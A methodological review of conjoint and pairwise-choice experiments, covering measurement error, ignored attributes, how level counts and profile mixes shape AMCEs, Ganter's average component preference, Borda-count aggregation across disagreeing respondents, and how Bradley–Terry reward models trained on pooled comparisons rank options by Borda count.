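They measured self-agreement by rerunning eight published political science experiments with 3,289 Americans. Respondents completed five tasks, then a sixth that repeated the first with the left and right profiles switched. Self-agreement ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% and averaged 77%, which implies that the original effect estimates were 22% to 32% too small. None of the 9,472 people in the whole project reported noticing a repeated question. The new AMCEs matched the published ones closely, with a median correlation of 0.9, so replication alone would not have exposed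 the bias.

Analysts can also estimate self-agreement from old data that don't include a repeated task. Clayton and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that the same person had answered, plotted how often the choices agreed against the number of attributes that differed, and extended the line to zero differences. The result was close to the direct measurement in all eight studies.

The correction matters most for comparisons between groups. Suppose an attribute has a true AMCE of 20 points among both older and younger respondents, but the older ones agree with themselves 82% of the time and the younger ones 68%. The shrinkage factors are 0.8 and 0.6, so the observed effects are 16 and 12 points. The four-point gap looks like a difference in values but reflects only a difference in consistency. Clayton and colleagues found that self-agreement differs between groups and is often lower among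 younger, nonwhite and male respondents. In their data, a four-point difference between men and women in attitudes to immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization shrank to half a point after correction and was no longer significant. Of 1,870 differences between subgroups, however, the correction enlarged 82%, reduced 12% and reversed 5%.

### Mistakes or changing preferences

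Dividing by the shrinkage factor is correct only if inconsistent answers are mistakes. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues advise against the correction if people follow a random utility model and make no swapping errors. They consider this unlikely, partly because experiments often contradict the model and partly because respondents described the differences between profiles as subtle. But random utility also predicts inconsistent answers when two options are close, so the second reason is not decisive.

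If the accuracy-and-length judges' noise is new each time they answer, they agree with themselves on only 65% of random pairs, even though they make no swapping errors. The correction would raise the AMCE of accuracy from 37.6 to 69 points, but judges who always chose the higher-scoring answer would produce an AMCE of only 50. The correction overshoots because it assumes that errors are unrelated to preferences, while these judges are inconsistent mainly when two answers have similar scores. The example exaggerates the problem because a quarter of its pairs are identical, but the same error could occur on a smaller scale in a real study.

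Clayton and colleagues found little evidence of such a pattern. They tested 48 pairs of news articles on two samples, and the pairs with low self-agreement in one sample were mostly different from those in the other. They could change self-agreement noticeably only with highly artificial profiles.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger pattern in choices about kidney allocation. Participants chose between 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the paper's two studies, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order. For each pair, *stability* was the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so its minimum was 50%.

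| Repeated pairs | Average stability |
|---|---|
| three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| three pairs that divided participants | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis answered each of the six pairs the same way every time they saw it. The sample may be unusually consistent, because it excludes the 30 of 82 recruits who answered fewer than half of the questions.

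These percentages are not directly comparable with self-agreement. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two random occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%. Allowing for differences between participants raises the average to nearly 80%, so on the divisive pairs people were about as consistent as Clayton and colleagues' respondents. A constant error rate does not fit the easy pairs, because a swapping error of 15% could not produce 99% stability. A researcher who repeats only an easy pair will correct too little, and one who repeats only a hard pair may correct too much, which is a good reason to repeat a randomly chosen task.

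Haste does not seem to explain the changes of mind, since participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, against 9 to 10). The number of differences between the patients does not explain them well either, since one of the stable pairs differed in all five attributes. Boerstler and colleagues found that a participant's answers to the divisive pairs were less stable when the participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the score gap). This fits random utility better than a fixed rate of slips, though undecided people who had to pick someone would produce the same pattern.

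Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. The models agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This comparison understates people's consistency because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while each session model was fitted to only one. A better benchmark is a simulated person who follows a fixed rule without errors. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated person agreed only 89% of the time, so a substantial part of the apparent instability comes from having too few answers per session. The remaining gap of nine percentage points is better evidence that people changed how they decided.

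### Ignored attributes

Some respondents save effort by ignoring an attribute, which choice researchers call *attribute non-attendance*. Suppose one commuter skips the line about tolls to finish a survey sooner, while another ignores tolls because an employer pays them. Neither person's answers depend on the toll, so a model gives it zero weight for both, even though the first commuter will care about the toll when it has to be paid.

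The consequences are largest when people ignore cost, because its weight is the divisor in every estimate of willingness to pay. Suppose commuters give a weight of 0.10 to each minute saved and 0.50 to each dollar, so that they value an hour at $12. If two routes differ only in price, by $4, commuters should choose the cheaper one 88% of the time. If a third of them ignore cost and pick at random in such pairs, that share falls to 75%. The estimated weight of a dollar then falls to 0.28, and the estimated value of an hour rises to about $21.

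*The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2005) studied this problem among car commuters in Sydney. The trips varied in attributes such as free-flowing time, stop-start time, tolls and running costs, and commuters also reported which attributes they had ignored. Models that assumed everyone had considered every attribute gave significantly different values for saving travel time than models that removed the attributes each person said they had ignored. An earlier version of the work, *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies* (Hensher, 2004), concluded that assuming full attention overstates willingness to pay. Hensher also acknowledged that people may ignore an attribute because it is irrelevant to them or because they want to simplify the task.

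Later studies confirm that the treatment of ignored attributes matters, but they do not establish which treatment is correct. *The implications on willingness to pay of a stochastic treatment* (2005) compared three approaches: allowing for uncertainty about why people had ignored an attribute, simply excluding the attribute, and assuming full attention. The estimated value of travel time differed noticeably among them. In a survey of Indian farmers, *Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits* found that only 28% considered every attribute. Nearly half ignored lodging, the tendency of wheat stalks to fall over. Removing the 5% of farmers who had considered only cost markedly changed the estimated willingness to pay for every trait.

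Asking people what they ignored is called the *stated* method. Its weakness is that people may misremember or want to appear diligent. *Mode and Frame Matter* predicted that interviewers would keep respondents engaged, but found that people in an internet panel were more likely to say they had considered everything than people who answered in person. The panel members may have paid more attention, or may only have said they did.

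The *inferred* method works from respondents' choices. The analyst assumes several hidden classes of respondents, fixes one or more weights at zero in each class, and estimates how many people belong to each. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, use a person's choices to infer which attributes that person considered. According to *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, research has not established whether the stated or the inferred method is better.

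Inferred results can depend heavily on the classes the analyst allows. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* estimated how many people considered every attribute before and after a reminder to pay attention. The share rose from 6% to 18% with one list of classes but was below 1% both times with another. Even when a class with a zero weight is well estimated, the analyst cannot tell from it whether its members were saving effort or did not care about the attribute. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* attempts to separate non-attendance from differences in taste, but additional questions make the distinction easier. For example, if people who seemed to ignore tolls respond to them in pairs that differ only in the toll, they were probably simplifying the longer task. They might instead be using tolls as a tie-breaker,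 and the researcher can check this by including some pairs in which a large toll conflicts with a small saving in time.

### Thresholds, rankings and tallies

Respondents can read every attribute and still not weigh them as a logit model assumes. In interviews about kidney patients, Keswani and colleagues found people who used a *threshold rule*, caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose having at least one dependent adds 2 to a patient's score and further dependents add nothing. If equal numbers of pairs compare 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 0 with 2 dependents, a logit model with one weight for the number of dependents gives an estimate of about 0.9 per dependent. It predicts that a patient with two dependents will be chosen over a patient with one 71% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

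A person who follows a lexicographic rule uses lesser attributes only to break ties. For three attributes with two levels each, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the order of this person's choices, but so do weights of 100, 10 and 1. The ratio between two weights is therefore meaningless here, even though changing the amount of noise doesn't affect it. A person who uses a *tallying rule* counts how many attributes favor each option and ignores the size of each advantage.

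Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can represent many such shortcuts. It first converts each attribute level into a number of points, using a curve learned from the person's choices, and then adds up the points for each option and compares the totals:

P(A over B) = σ(sum over attributes of [points for A's level − points for B's level])

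An ordinary logit is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A threshold appears as a step, and an ignored attribute appears as a flat line. The model can also use different curves depending on the level of one other attribute.

Cousins and colleagues fitted the model separately to 70% of each participant's answers in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, then used it to predict the rest. They left out the six repeated pairs. They also tested the model on five simulated people who followed known rules.

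| Data | Logit, correct predictions | Version of the new model with logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| first kidney study, 15 people | 90% | 90% |
| second kidney study, 40 people | 89% | 90% |
| five simulated people | 85% | 89% |

In the new model's fit for one participant, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents. A logit captured neither pattern, yet it predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% correct against 78%, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests). The simulations show that the new model can recover a shortcut that someone really uses. But for the real participants, the nearly equal accuracy means that their choices provide little evidence that the more detailed description is true.

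Pairs designed around the suspected rule would be a stronger test. To check this participant's threshold, a researcher could show two patients who differ only in that one has one dependent and the other has two. If the participant follows the conditional rule, a given difference in years of life should affect the choice between two patients without dependents, but not between two patients who each have one. Giving every level its own weight, as many conjoint analysts already do, is enough to reveal the threshold, but detecting the conditional rule also requires an interaction term between dependents and years of life.

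## How the number and frequency of attribute levels change the weights

Researchers usually summarize respondents' choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute. Even if respondents make no errors and take no shortcuts, an attribute's AMCE depends partly on how many levels the researcher gives it, how often each level appears, and the mix of other attributes in the profiles. Two studies of the same people can therefore report different effects for the same preference.

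### Pairs that share a level

When both profiles in a pair have the same level of an attribute, respondents pick one of them, so profiles with that level win exactly half the time. These pairs contain no information about which level people prefer, but they count toward the AMCE.

Suppose the researcher draws levels independently, and levels a and b appear in shares f(a) and f(b) of the profiles. The AMCE of a against b is largest when a beats every other level and b loses to every other level:

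share of a-profiles chosen = f(a) × 1/2 + (1 − f(a)) × 1 = 1 − f(a)/2

share of b-profiles chosen = f(b) × 1/2 + (1 − f(b)) × 0 = f(b)/2

largest possible AMCE = 1 − (f(a) + f(b))/2

If an attribute has K equally likely levels, both frequencies are 1/K and the maximum AMCE is 1 − 1/K. Ganter (2021) derives this bound and the corresponding minimum, −(1 − 1/K), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*. An attribute that decides every choice therefore has an AMCE of at most 50 percentage points with two levels, 75 with four and 90 with ten. This is why judges who always prefer an accurate answer produce an AMCE of only 50 points for accuracy.

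The same arithmetic also shrinks the measured effect of weaker preferences. Suppose long answers beat short ones 80% of the time, and half of all answers are long. Long answers then win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of all their comparisons and short ones win 35%, so the AMCE is 30 points. Someone who sees only the AMCE could easily underestimate how often long answers beat short ones.

This ceiling doesn't apply to the Moral Machine's scenes about a single attribute, because those scenes always set one level against the other. Its AMCE of 58 points for sparing humans over pets would be impossible in a fully randomized experiment with two levels, so comparing AMCEs between the two kinds of study makes little sense.

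### The average component preference

Ganter argues that the AMCE measures how much a level helps a profile get selected from a particular field of competitors, while most researchers want to know what people prefer. Pairs with a shared level belong in an average that measures this advantage, because being a lawyer helps a candidate little if most rivals are lawyers too, but they don't belong in a description of preferences.

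Ganter reviewed 61 forced-choice conjoint articles in six political science journals to see which question researchers had in mind. Ganter classified 52 as studies of preferences, nine as mixed, and none as purely about a selection process, yet 59 of the 61 used the AMCE or something derived from it. Ganter alone classified the articles, using categories from the same paper, but a few disputed cases would not change the pattern.

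Ganter's alternative is the *average component preference* (ACP), which compares a level only with other levels of the same attribute:

ACP(a) = average over every other level x of [share of pairs that a wins against x] − 0.5

The measure runs from −0.5 for a level that always loses to other levels to 0.5 for one that always wins, and zero means the level wins half the time. To estimate it, the analyst sets aside the pairs with a shared level and calculates how often one level beats the other in each remaining combination. A linear regression can do this in one step. The analyst then subtracts 0.5 from each share and averages the results, usually giving every rival level the same weight. Ganter tested the procedure on 5,000 simulated datasets with known preferences. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

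With equally likely levels and no excluded combinations, the two measures have a simple relationship:

AMCE(a against b) = (1 − 1/K) × [ACP(a) − ACP(b)]

The multiplier is the same for every comparison within an attribute, so both measures rank the attribute's levels identically. Ganter's criticism therefore barely weakens a finding that respondents prefer doctors to janitors. It matters much more for a claim that occupation influences choices more than gender does, because the multiplier differs between attributes with different numbers of levels.

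The ACP still depends on which levels the researcher includes. Suppose 100 judges look only at length, and 80 prefer long answers to short ones while 20 prefer the reverse. The researcher could add a medium length, which every judge places between the other two, or a one-word answer, which every judge ranks last.

| Lengths in the experiment | Long beats short | AMCE, long against short | ACP of long minus ACP of short |
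|---|---|---|---|
| long, short | 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| long, medium, short | 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| long, short, one word | 80% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Adding the medium length changes the AMCE but not the difference in ACPs. Adding the one-word answer changes both, because long and short answers both beat it easily, which makes them look more alike. Only the direct share stays the same, at 80%. Strezhnev's software package *afcp* estimates a similar direct quantity, the *average feature choice probability*. Direct comparisons need a lot of data, because with ten equally likely levels, only 2% of pairs compare any two given levels.

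### Unrealistic profiles

An AMCE also depends on the levels of the other attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2021), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed used a uniform distribution, in which every level of an attribute is equally likely. Such an experiment gives a profile that is rare in real life as much influence on the AMCE as a common one.

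How often each level appears changes the average marginal component effect (AMCE) whenever attributes interact. Suppose being a woman adds 6 points to the chances of candidates who would cut the military budget and subtracts 6 from the chances of everyone else. If the two positions are equally common, the AMCE of being a woman is zero. If 90% of candidates would cut the budget, it is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 points. Both figures are correct averages of the same preferences.

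Attributes can interact in this sense even when their logit weights are additive, because a given advantage in score changes the choice probability most when the two options are otherwise close. This is why length had a larger AMCE in the accuracy-and-length example when most answers were accurate.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden (2019), in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates for Congress or the presidency. The candidates varied in 13 attributes, all drawn uniformly. As a result, two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the 296 Republican legislators in the real Congress of the time. The reanalysis replaced the uniform mix with the characteristics of real legislators from each party:

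| Mix of other attributes | Effect of being a woman, running for Congress (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| uniform | −0.09 |
| like Republican legislators | −1.98 |
| like Democratic legislators | +5.69 |

The original study concluded that gender made little difference in congressional races. With realistic profiles, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, women's disadvantage was about 2.4 points under the uniform mix and similar under both realistic mixes, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

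Splitting the original results by party would not have been enough to find this, because party itself explained less than a fifth of the gap between the uniform and Democratic figures. The rest came from many small interactions, including about 1.6 points from candidates' positions on military spending.

The two realistic figures are less certain than they look, because respondents never saw the realistic profiles. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all two-way interactions to the original answers, treated it as the truth, and simulated new experiments from it. The confidence interval for the Democratic figure, 4.1 to 7.3 points, therefore reflects the precision of such an experiment but not the uncertainty in the fitted model. When they instead reweighted the original answers, the estimates were similar but the intervals were much wider. For congressional and presidential candidates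 combined, the effects were −2.9 points with the Republican mix and +2.8 with the Democratic one, and both intervals included zero. The reanalysis shows convincingly that the mix of profiles can matter, but measuring the effects precisely would take a new experiment.

The effect is larger in their second case, Peterson's (2017) study of how much voters favor candidates of their own party. Peterson randomized which of nine other facts respondents saw about each candidate. Belonging to the respondent's party would raise a candidate's chances by 62 points if each fact appeared only 20% of the time, but by 38 points if each appeared 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from showing the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending. Respondents had apparently been using party to guess these positions, so much of the weight on party in profiles with few facts reflects policy preferences.

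### Choosing a mix of profiles

If a study is meant to describe choices among real candidates, products or answers, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend building their real frequencies into the design. The researcher can do this in three ways:

- Draw whole profiles as they occur in reality. This is the most faithful option, but it requires data on how all the attributes occur together.
- Draw each attribute separately at its real frequency. This needs much less data and keeps the attributes independent, but the resulting AMCE is right only if no three attributes interact.
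- Draw the one or two attributes of interest uniformly and the rest realistically. This usually gives the most precise estimates for those few attributes.

The design that draws whole profiles makes attributes vary together again, so the analyst has to weight the answers to separate them.

Reweighting answers from a finished experiment is cheaper but wasteful. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

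effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 profiles, half with a trait that 95% of real profiles have. Weighting the profiles to match the real ones gives those with the trait a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and the others a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, for an effective sample size of about 550. With three such traits, drawn independently, the effective sample size falls to about 170.

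A realistic mix is not always better. A political scientist who wants to know whether voters would accept a pro-choice Republican has to show them some, even if such candidates are rare. Developers who train a system to maximize a reward model also need to know about unusual answers, because the system may start producing them. When there is no obvious target mix, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest calculating the AMCE under several plausible mixes and reporting how much it changes.

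### When more levels change the answers

Marketing researchers had noticed decades earlier that an attribute seems more important when it has more levels, which is known as the *number-of-levels effect*. They usually measure importance as the gap between the scores of the best and worst levels. *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels in Conjoint* (Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein, 1990) found that adding intermediate levels can widen this gap even when the extremes stay the same. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint software, describes a later study by Wittink in which raising the number of levels for a refrigerator's energy cost from two to four more than doubled that attribute's importance.

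When respondents rank profiles, each extra level puts more ranks between the best and the worst, which explains part of the effect. But Wittink and colleagues found that the effect was just as strong when people rated profiles on a scale, where they can give the two extremes the same ratings however many levels lie between them. This suggests that the extra levels change how people respond. The three studies in *Attentional Contrast during Sequential Judgments* (2008) support the explanation that respondents see each level of a many-level attribute less often, and that these less familiar levels draw attention away from attributes whose few levels have become familiar.

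The number-of-levels effect is a different problem from Ganter's ceiling. The ceiling comes from averaging, so an analyst can remove it afterward by setting aside pairs with a shared level. But if people pay more attention to an attribute because it has more levels, the effect is in their answers, and switching from AMCEs to ACPs or logit weights will not remove it.

An experiment can separate the effect of averaging from a change in the judges' own weights. The researcher randomly assigns half of the judges to see answers of two lengths and the other half to see four lengths with the same extremes, then compares only the pairs that set the longest answer against the shortest. If the longest answer wins 80% of these pairs in both groups, any difference in the AMCEs comes from the averaging. If it wins 80% with two lengths and 88% with four, the extra levels have raised the judges' own weight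 on length from 1.4 to 2.

The evidence from rankings and ratings does not establish how large the behavioral effect is in forced pairs, and it is unclear how far the effect grows as levels are added. *Does the NOL Effect Fade after 4 Levels of a Quantitative Attribute?* (Orme and Hewitt, 2023) cites a 2000 paper suggesting that it fades after three or four levels. Giving attributes the same number of levels where possible reduces both problems, although gender will usually have fewer levels than price.

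### Comparing importance across attributes

Ganter proposes two measures for comparing whole attributes. The *range* is the highest ACP among an attribute's levels minus the lowest. The *variability* is twice the average distance of the ACPs from zero. The two are equal when all the ACPs are equally far from zero, and the range is larger when some are closer to zero than others. In the length example, adding the medium answer leaves the range at 0.6 but lowers the variability from 0.6 to 0.4.

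Ganter applied both measures to the immigration experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, in which respondents chose which of two immigrants to admit. An immigrant's job plans mattered most and gender least. The AMCE can't exceed 50 points for gender, which has two levels, or 75 points for job plans, which have four. Switching to ACPs doubled the measured gap for gender and increased the gaps for job plans by only a third. Gender still came last, so its low rank is not just due to the ceiling.

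Occupation's rank was less clear. Because of the experiment's restrictions on professions, Ganter compared the attributes again among profiles with a college degree. Occupation still had a larger range than gender, but variability no longer distinguished the two. A few occupations may have large effects while most make little difference, which a single importance score would not show.

With either measure, an attribute's apparent importance depends on how far apart the researcher sets its extreme levels. Price will look unimportant if it varies between $10 and $11 and decisive if it varies between $10 and $100. It is safer to compare specific changes, such as "a $5 discount moved choices more than a one-day faster delivery", than to claim that people care more about price than speed.

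Readers can partly correct published results. If an attribute's K levels were equally likely and unrestricted, dividing its AMCE by 1 − 1/K gives the difference in ACPs. An AMCE of 30 points therefore corresponds to a difference of 60 points for an attribute with two levels, but 33 points for one with ten. Readers can make this correction only if researchers publish every level and its frequency. Researchers should also report how often each level won against each other level, the number of pairs each share is based on, and the AMCEs under both the experimental mix of profiles and the mix they want to apply the results to.

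## Averaging over people who disagree

An AMCE averages over respondents as well as profiles, and a logit fitted to everyone's answers assigns them all the same weights. When people disagree, the resulting weights may not match any one person's. Suppose half of the judges give accuracy a weight of 4 and the other half ignore it. The accurate answer wins 98% of the first group's comparisons and 50% of the second group's, or 74% overall, so a pooled logit gives accuracy a weight of about 1.05. No judge has that weight, and it is well below the average of the two true weights, which is 2.

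Pooling can also produce an effect with the opposite sign from most people's preference.

### Three voters

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues describe three voters and eight possible candidates. Each candidate has three attributes, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. Each voter ranks all eight candidates and always votes for the higher-ranked of any two. The first voter cares most about A. The other two care most about C, in opposite directions, and use A only to break ties.

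| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities, in order | A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | C = 1, B = 1, A = 0 | C = 0, B = 1, A = 0 |
| Ranks of candidates with A = 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Ranks of candidates with A = 0 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Average rank with A = 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average rank with A = 0 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of A = 1 | +0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

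A candidate who moves up one place in a voter's ranking beats one more of the eight possible opponents, so the chance of getting that voter's vote rises by 1/8. The effect of A = 1 on each voter is therefore the gap between the two average ranks divided by 8. For the first voter, this is (6.5 − 2.5) / 8 = 0.5, and for each of the others it is (4 − 5) / 8 = −0.125. If all candidates are equally likely to appear, the AMCE is the average of the three effects:

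(0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125) / 3 = 0.083

The AMCE is about 8 percentage points in favor of A = 1, although two of the three voters prefer A = 0.

The same calculation gives an AMCE of 25 points for B and 4 points for C. C's is low because the two voters who put C first have opposite preferences about it, which cancel out. An analyst who ranked the attributes by AMCE would conclude that B matters most and C least, even though no voter puts B first.

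### The Borda count

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers even when every respondent is rational. The paper traces this to the AMCE's connection with the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. When all levels are equally likely and independent, the AMCE is proportional to the difference in average points between profiles with one level and profiles with the other. Bansak and colleagues later extended the result to any mix of profiles, as long as the experiment draws the two profiles in a pair independently.

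A voter who puts an attribute first shifts many points between its levels, and a voter who uses it only to break ties shifts few. The AMCE therefore combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Intensity here means the number of places by which an attribute moves a profile in someone's ranking, and that number depends on the other attributes in the experiment. It does not measure how much the outcome affects one person's life compared with another's.

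Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, presents an example from Abramson and colleagues in which five voters rank candidates by gender and party:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | male Republican | female Republican | male Democrat | female Democrat |
| two | female Democrat | female Republican | male Democrat | male Republican |

Within either party, voters prefer the man by three to two, and men win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman. But being a man raises a candidate by one place on average for the first three voters and lowers him by two places for the others. The net effect is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 5 = −0.2 places. Each candidate has three possible opponents, so the AMCE is −0.2 / 3 = −0.067. It is negative because men win three contests narrowly and lose the fourth, between a male Democrat and a female Republican, by five votes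 to none.

Abramson and colleagues also show how to calculate bounds on the share of respondents who prefer a given level. These bounds can be very wide. With three two-level attributes, as in the three-voter example, someone who prefers A = 1 when all else is equal contributes between 0.125 and 0.5 to the AMCE, and someone who prefers A = 0 contributes between −0.5 and −0.125. An AMCE of 8 points is then compatible with anywhere from 33% to 93% of people preferring A = 1. With eight two-level attributes, the range is 17% to 100%.

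### Effects on vote share

Bansak and colleagues argue that the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share. They accept that this is different from majority preference, but consider it more useful for studying elections. For example, an AMCE of −2 points for male candidates means that being a man lowers expected vote share by 2 percentage points, provided the voters and candidates in the election resemble those in the experiment. This holds regardless of how much voters disagree or how the attributes interact.

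On this view, intensity belongs in the measure because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. Bansak and colleagues give the example of voters who prefer candidates who share their own handedness. A huge majority would then prefer right-handed candidates when everything else is equal, but this preference would hardly ever change a vote, so the AMCE for handedness would be close to zero.

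The three-voter example also supports their argument. Candidates with A = 1 can meet candidates with A = 0 in 16 contests, and they win ten of them. The first voter always supports them, so they need only one more vote, which they get whenever the candidates differ on C. A party that wants to win this election should therefore nominate someone with A = 1, even though two of the three voters prefer A = 0. Choosing a nominee by AMCE doesn't always work, though. In the five-voter example, the AMCE favors women, but men win most contests. Bansak and colleagues warn against reading an AMCE as a change in the probability of winning.

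They also argue that typical conjoint data contain too little information about each person to estimate the share who prefer a level. In their supplementary materials, they simulated 1,001 voters who each judged ten pairs of candidates with eight attributes. When they classified each voter by the level that voter chose more often, the estimated shares were severely biased toward 50%.

A simple calculation shows why. When an attribute has two levels, only about five of a respondent's ten pairs differ on it. Suppose 90% of people prefer one level and choose it in 60% of such pairs, while the other 10% prefer the other level just as strongly. Classifying each person by the level they chose more often in five pairs is correct only 68.3% of the time, so the estimated share is 0.9 × 0.683 + 0.1 × 0.317 ≈ 65% instead of 90%. The probability that a candidate wins an election is easier to estimate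 because it depends on the electorate's combined choices, which an analyst can model using everyone's answers. In the same simulations, estimates of that probability were off by less than half a percentage point on average.

By 2020, Imai had concluded that the two sides agreed about the mathematics and differed only over which quantity was appropriate. Bansak and colleagues support their choice with a review of 82 articles on voting, 87% of which had vote share or an individual's vote as a key outcome. But they deliberately left out conjoint studies, so the review does not show how researchers interpret AMCEs. Ganter's review of conjoint articles is more relevant to that question, and it supports the position of Abramson and colleagues because it classified most of the articles as studies of preferences. An AMCE is the right quantity for a campaign manager who wants more votes, but not for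 a researcher who wants to report what most people prefer. The vote-share interpretation also helps little in a study of moral values, where there may be no election to predict.

### Models that allow people to differ

The simplest remedy is to analyze groups separately. Researchers often compare AMCEs between groups, but the comparison depends on which level they use as the baseline. Suppose two groups choose answers of different lengths at these rates:

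| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 60% | 40% |

The AMCE of long answers is 10 points higher in group 2 than in group 1 if short answers are the baseline, but 10 points lower if medium answers are, even though the two groups chose long answers equally often. The percentages in the table are *marginal means*, which show how favorably people view profiles with a particular level, ignoring the other attributes (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley 2020, quoted in marginaleffects' software guide *Conjoint experiments*). Marginal means have no baseline, so they are safer for comparing groups.

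Subgroup analysis has two weaknesses. The first is that testing many groups produces false findings. If 20 comparisons involve no real difference, about one will still be significant at the 5% level. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares several statistical and machine-learning methods and proposes one designed to keep false positives rare. The second is that people in the same group may disagree for reasons the researcher did not record.

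A *mixed logit* does not need to know the groups in advance. It assumes that each person has their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population, and estimates that distribution. The probability of choosing A is then an average over people:

P(A over B) = average over people of σ(sum of weight × attribute difference)

The standard version assumes that each weight is normally distributed across people, so the analyst estimates its mean and standard deviation. If length has a mean weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 69% of people prefer long answers and 31% prefer short ones.

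Information about how much weights vary between people comes mainly from repeated answers by the same people. Suppose half of the judges give length a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. Long answers win half of their comparisons with short ones, as they would if nobody cared about length. But if each judge compares two such pairs, 79% will choose the long answer both times or the short answer both times, compared with 50% if nobody cared.

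A normal distribution describes these judges poorly, because one with the same mean and spread would put 38% of weights between −1 and 1, where there are none. A *latent-class model* would fit them better. It works like the hidden-class models of ignored attributes, but estimates every class's weights instead of fixing some at zero. Here too, a class may reflect something other than values, since people who answered carelessly can look like a class of people who care little about anything.

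In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) replace the assumed distribution with a neural network that predicts each respondent's weights from characteristics such as party, age and education. They aim to estimate the share that the reply to Abramson and colleagues, which Hainmueller also worked on, considered impossible to estimate without a model of this kind. In a candidate experiment by Saha and Weeks (2022), the average effect of gender was close to zero, yet the new method estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates. The average effect of a candidate's empathy was also close to zero, but in this case because Democrats rewarded empathy and Republicans penalized it.

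These estimates assume that the effects of a profile's attributes add up, unless the analyst includes interactions. They also assume that people's recorded characteristics predict their disagreements, because the model can't detect disagreement otherwise. If 60% of every demographic group preferred women and the other 40% preferred men just as strongly, the network would predict a small preference for women in every respondent, and the estimated share preferring women would be 100%. The 83% is therefore more convincing as evidence that a near-zero average can hide a lopsided preference than as a count of individuals.

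### The Borda count in reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many annotators without recording who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, which they define as an option's average probability of winning against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, treats this as an established result.

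The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each option any score. The main step is short. Fitting the model adjusts each option's score until its predicted win shares add up to its actual ones:

sum over all options c of σ(s(a) − s(c)) = sum over all options c of a's actual share of wins against c

If option a has a higher score than option b, every term on the left is larger for a than for b. So a must have more actual wins in total, and therefore a higher Borda count. The small penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues add to the loss does not change the order.

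A third answer can therefore reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60 judges rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

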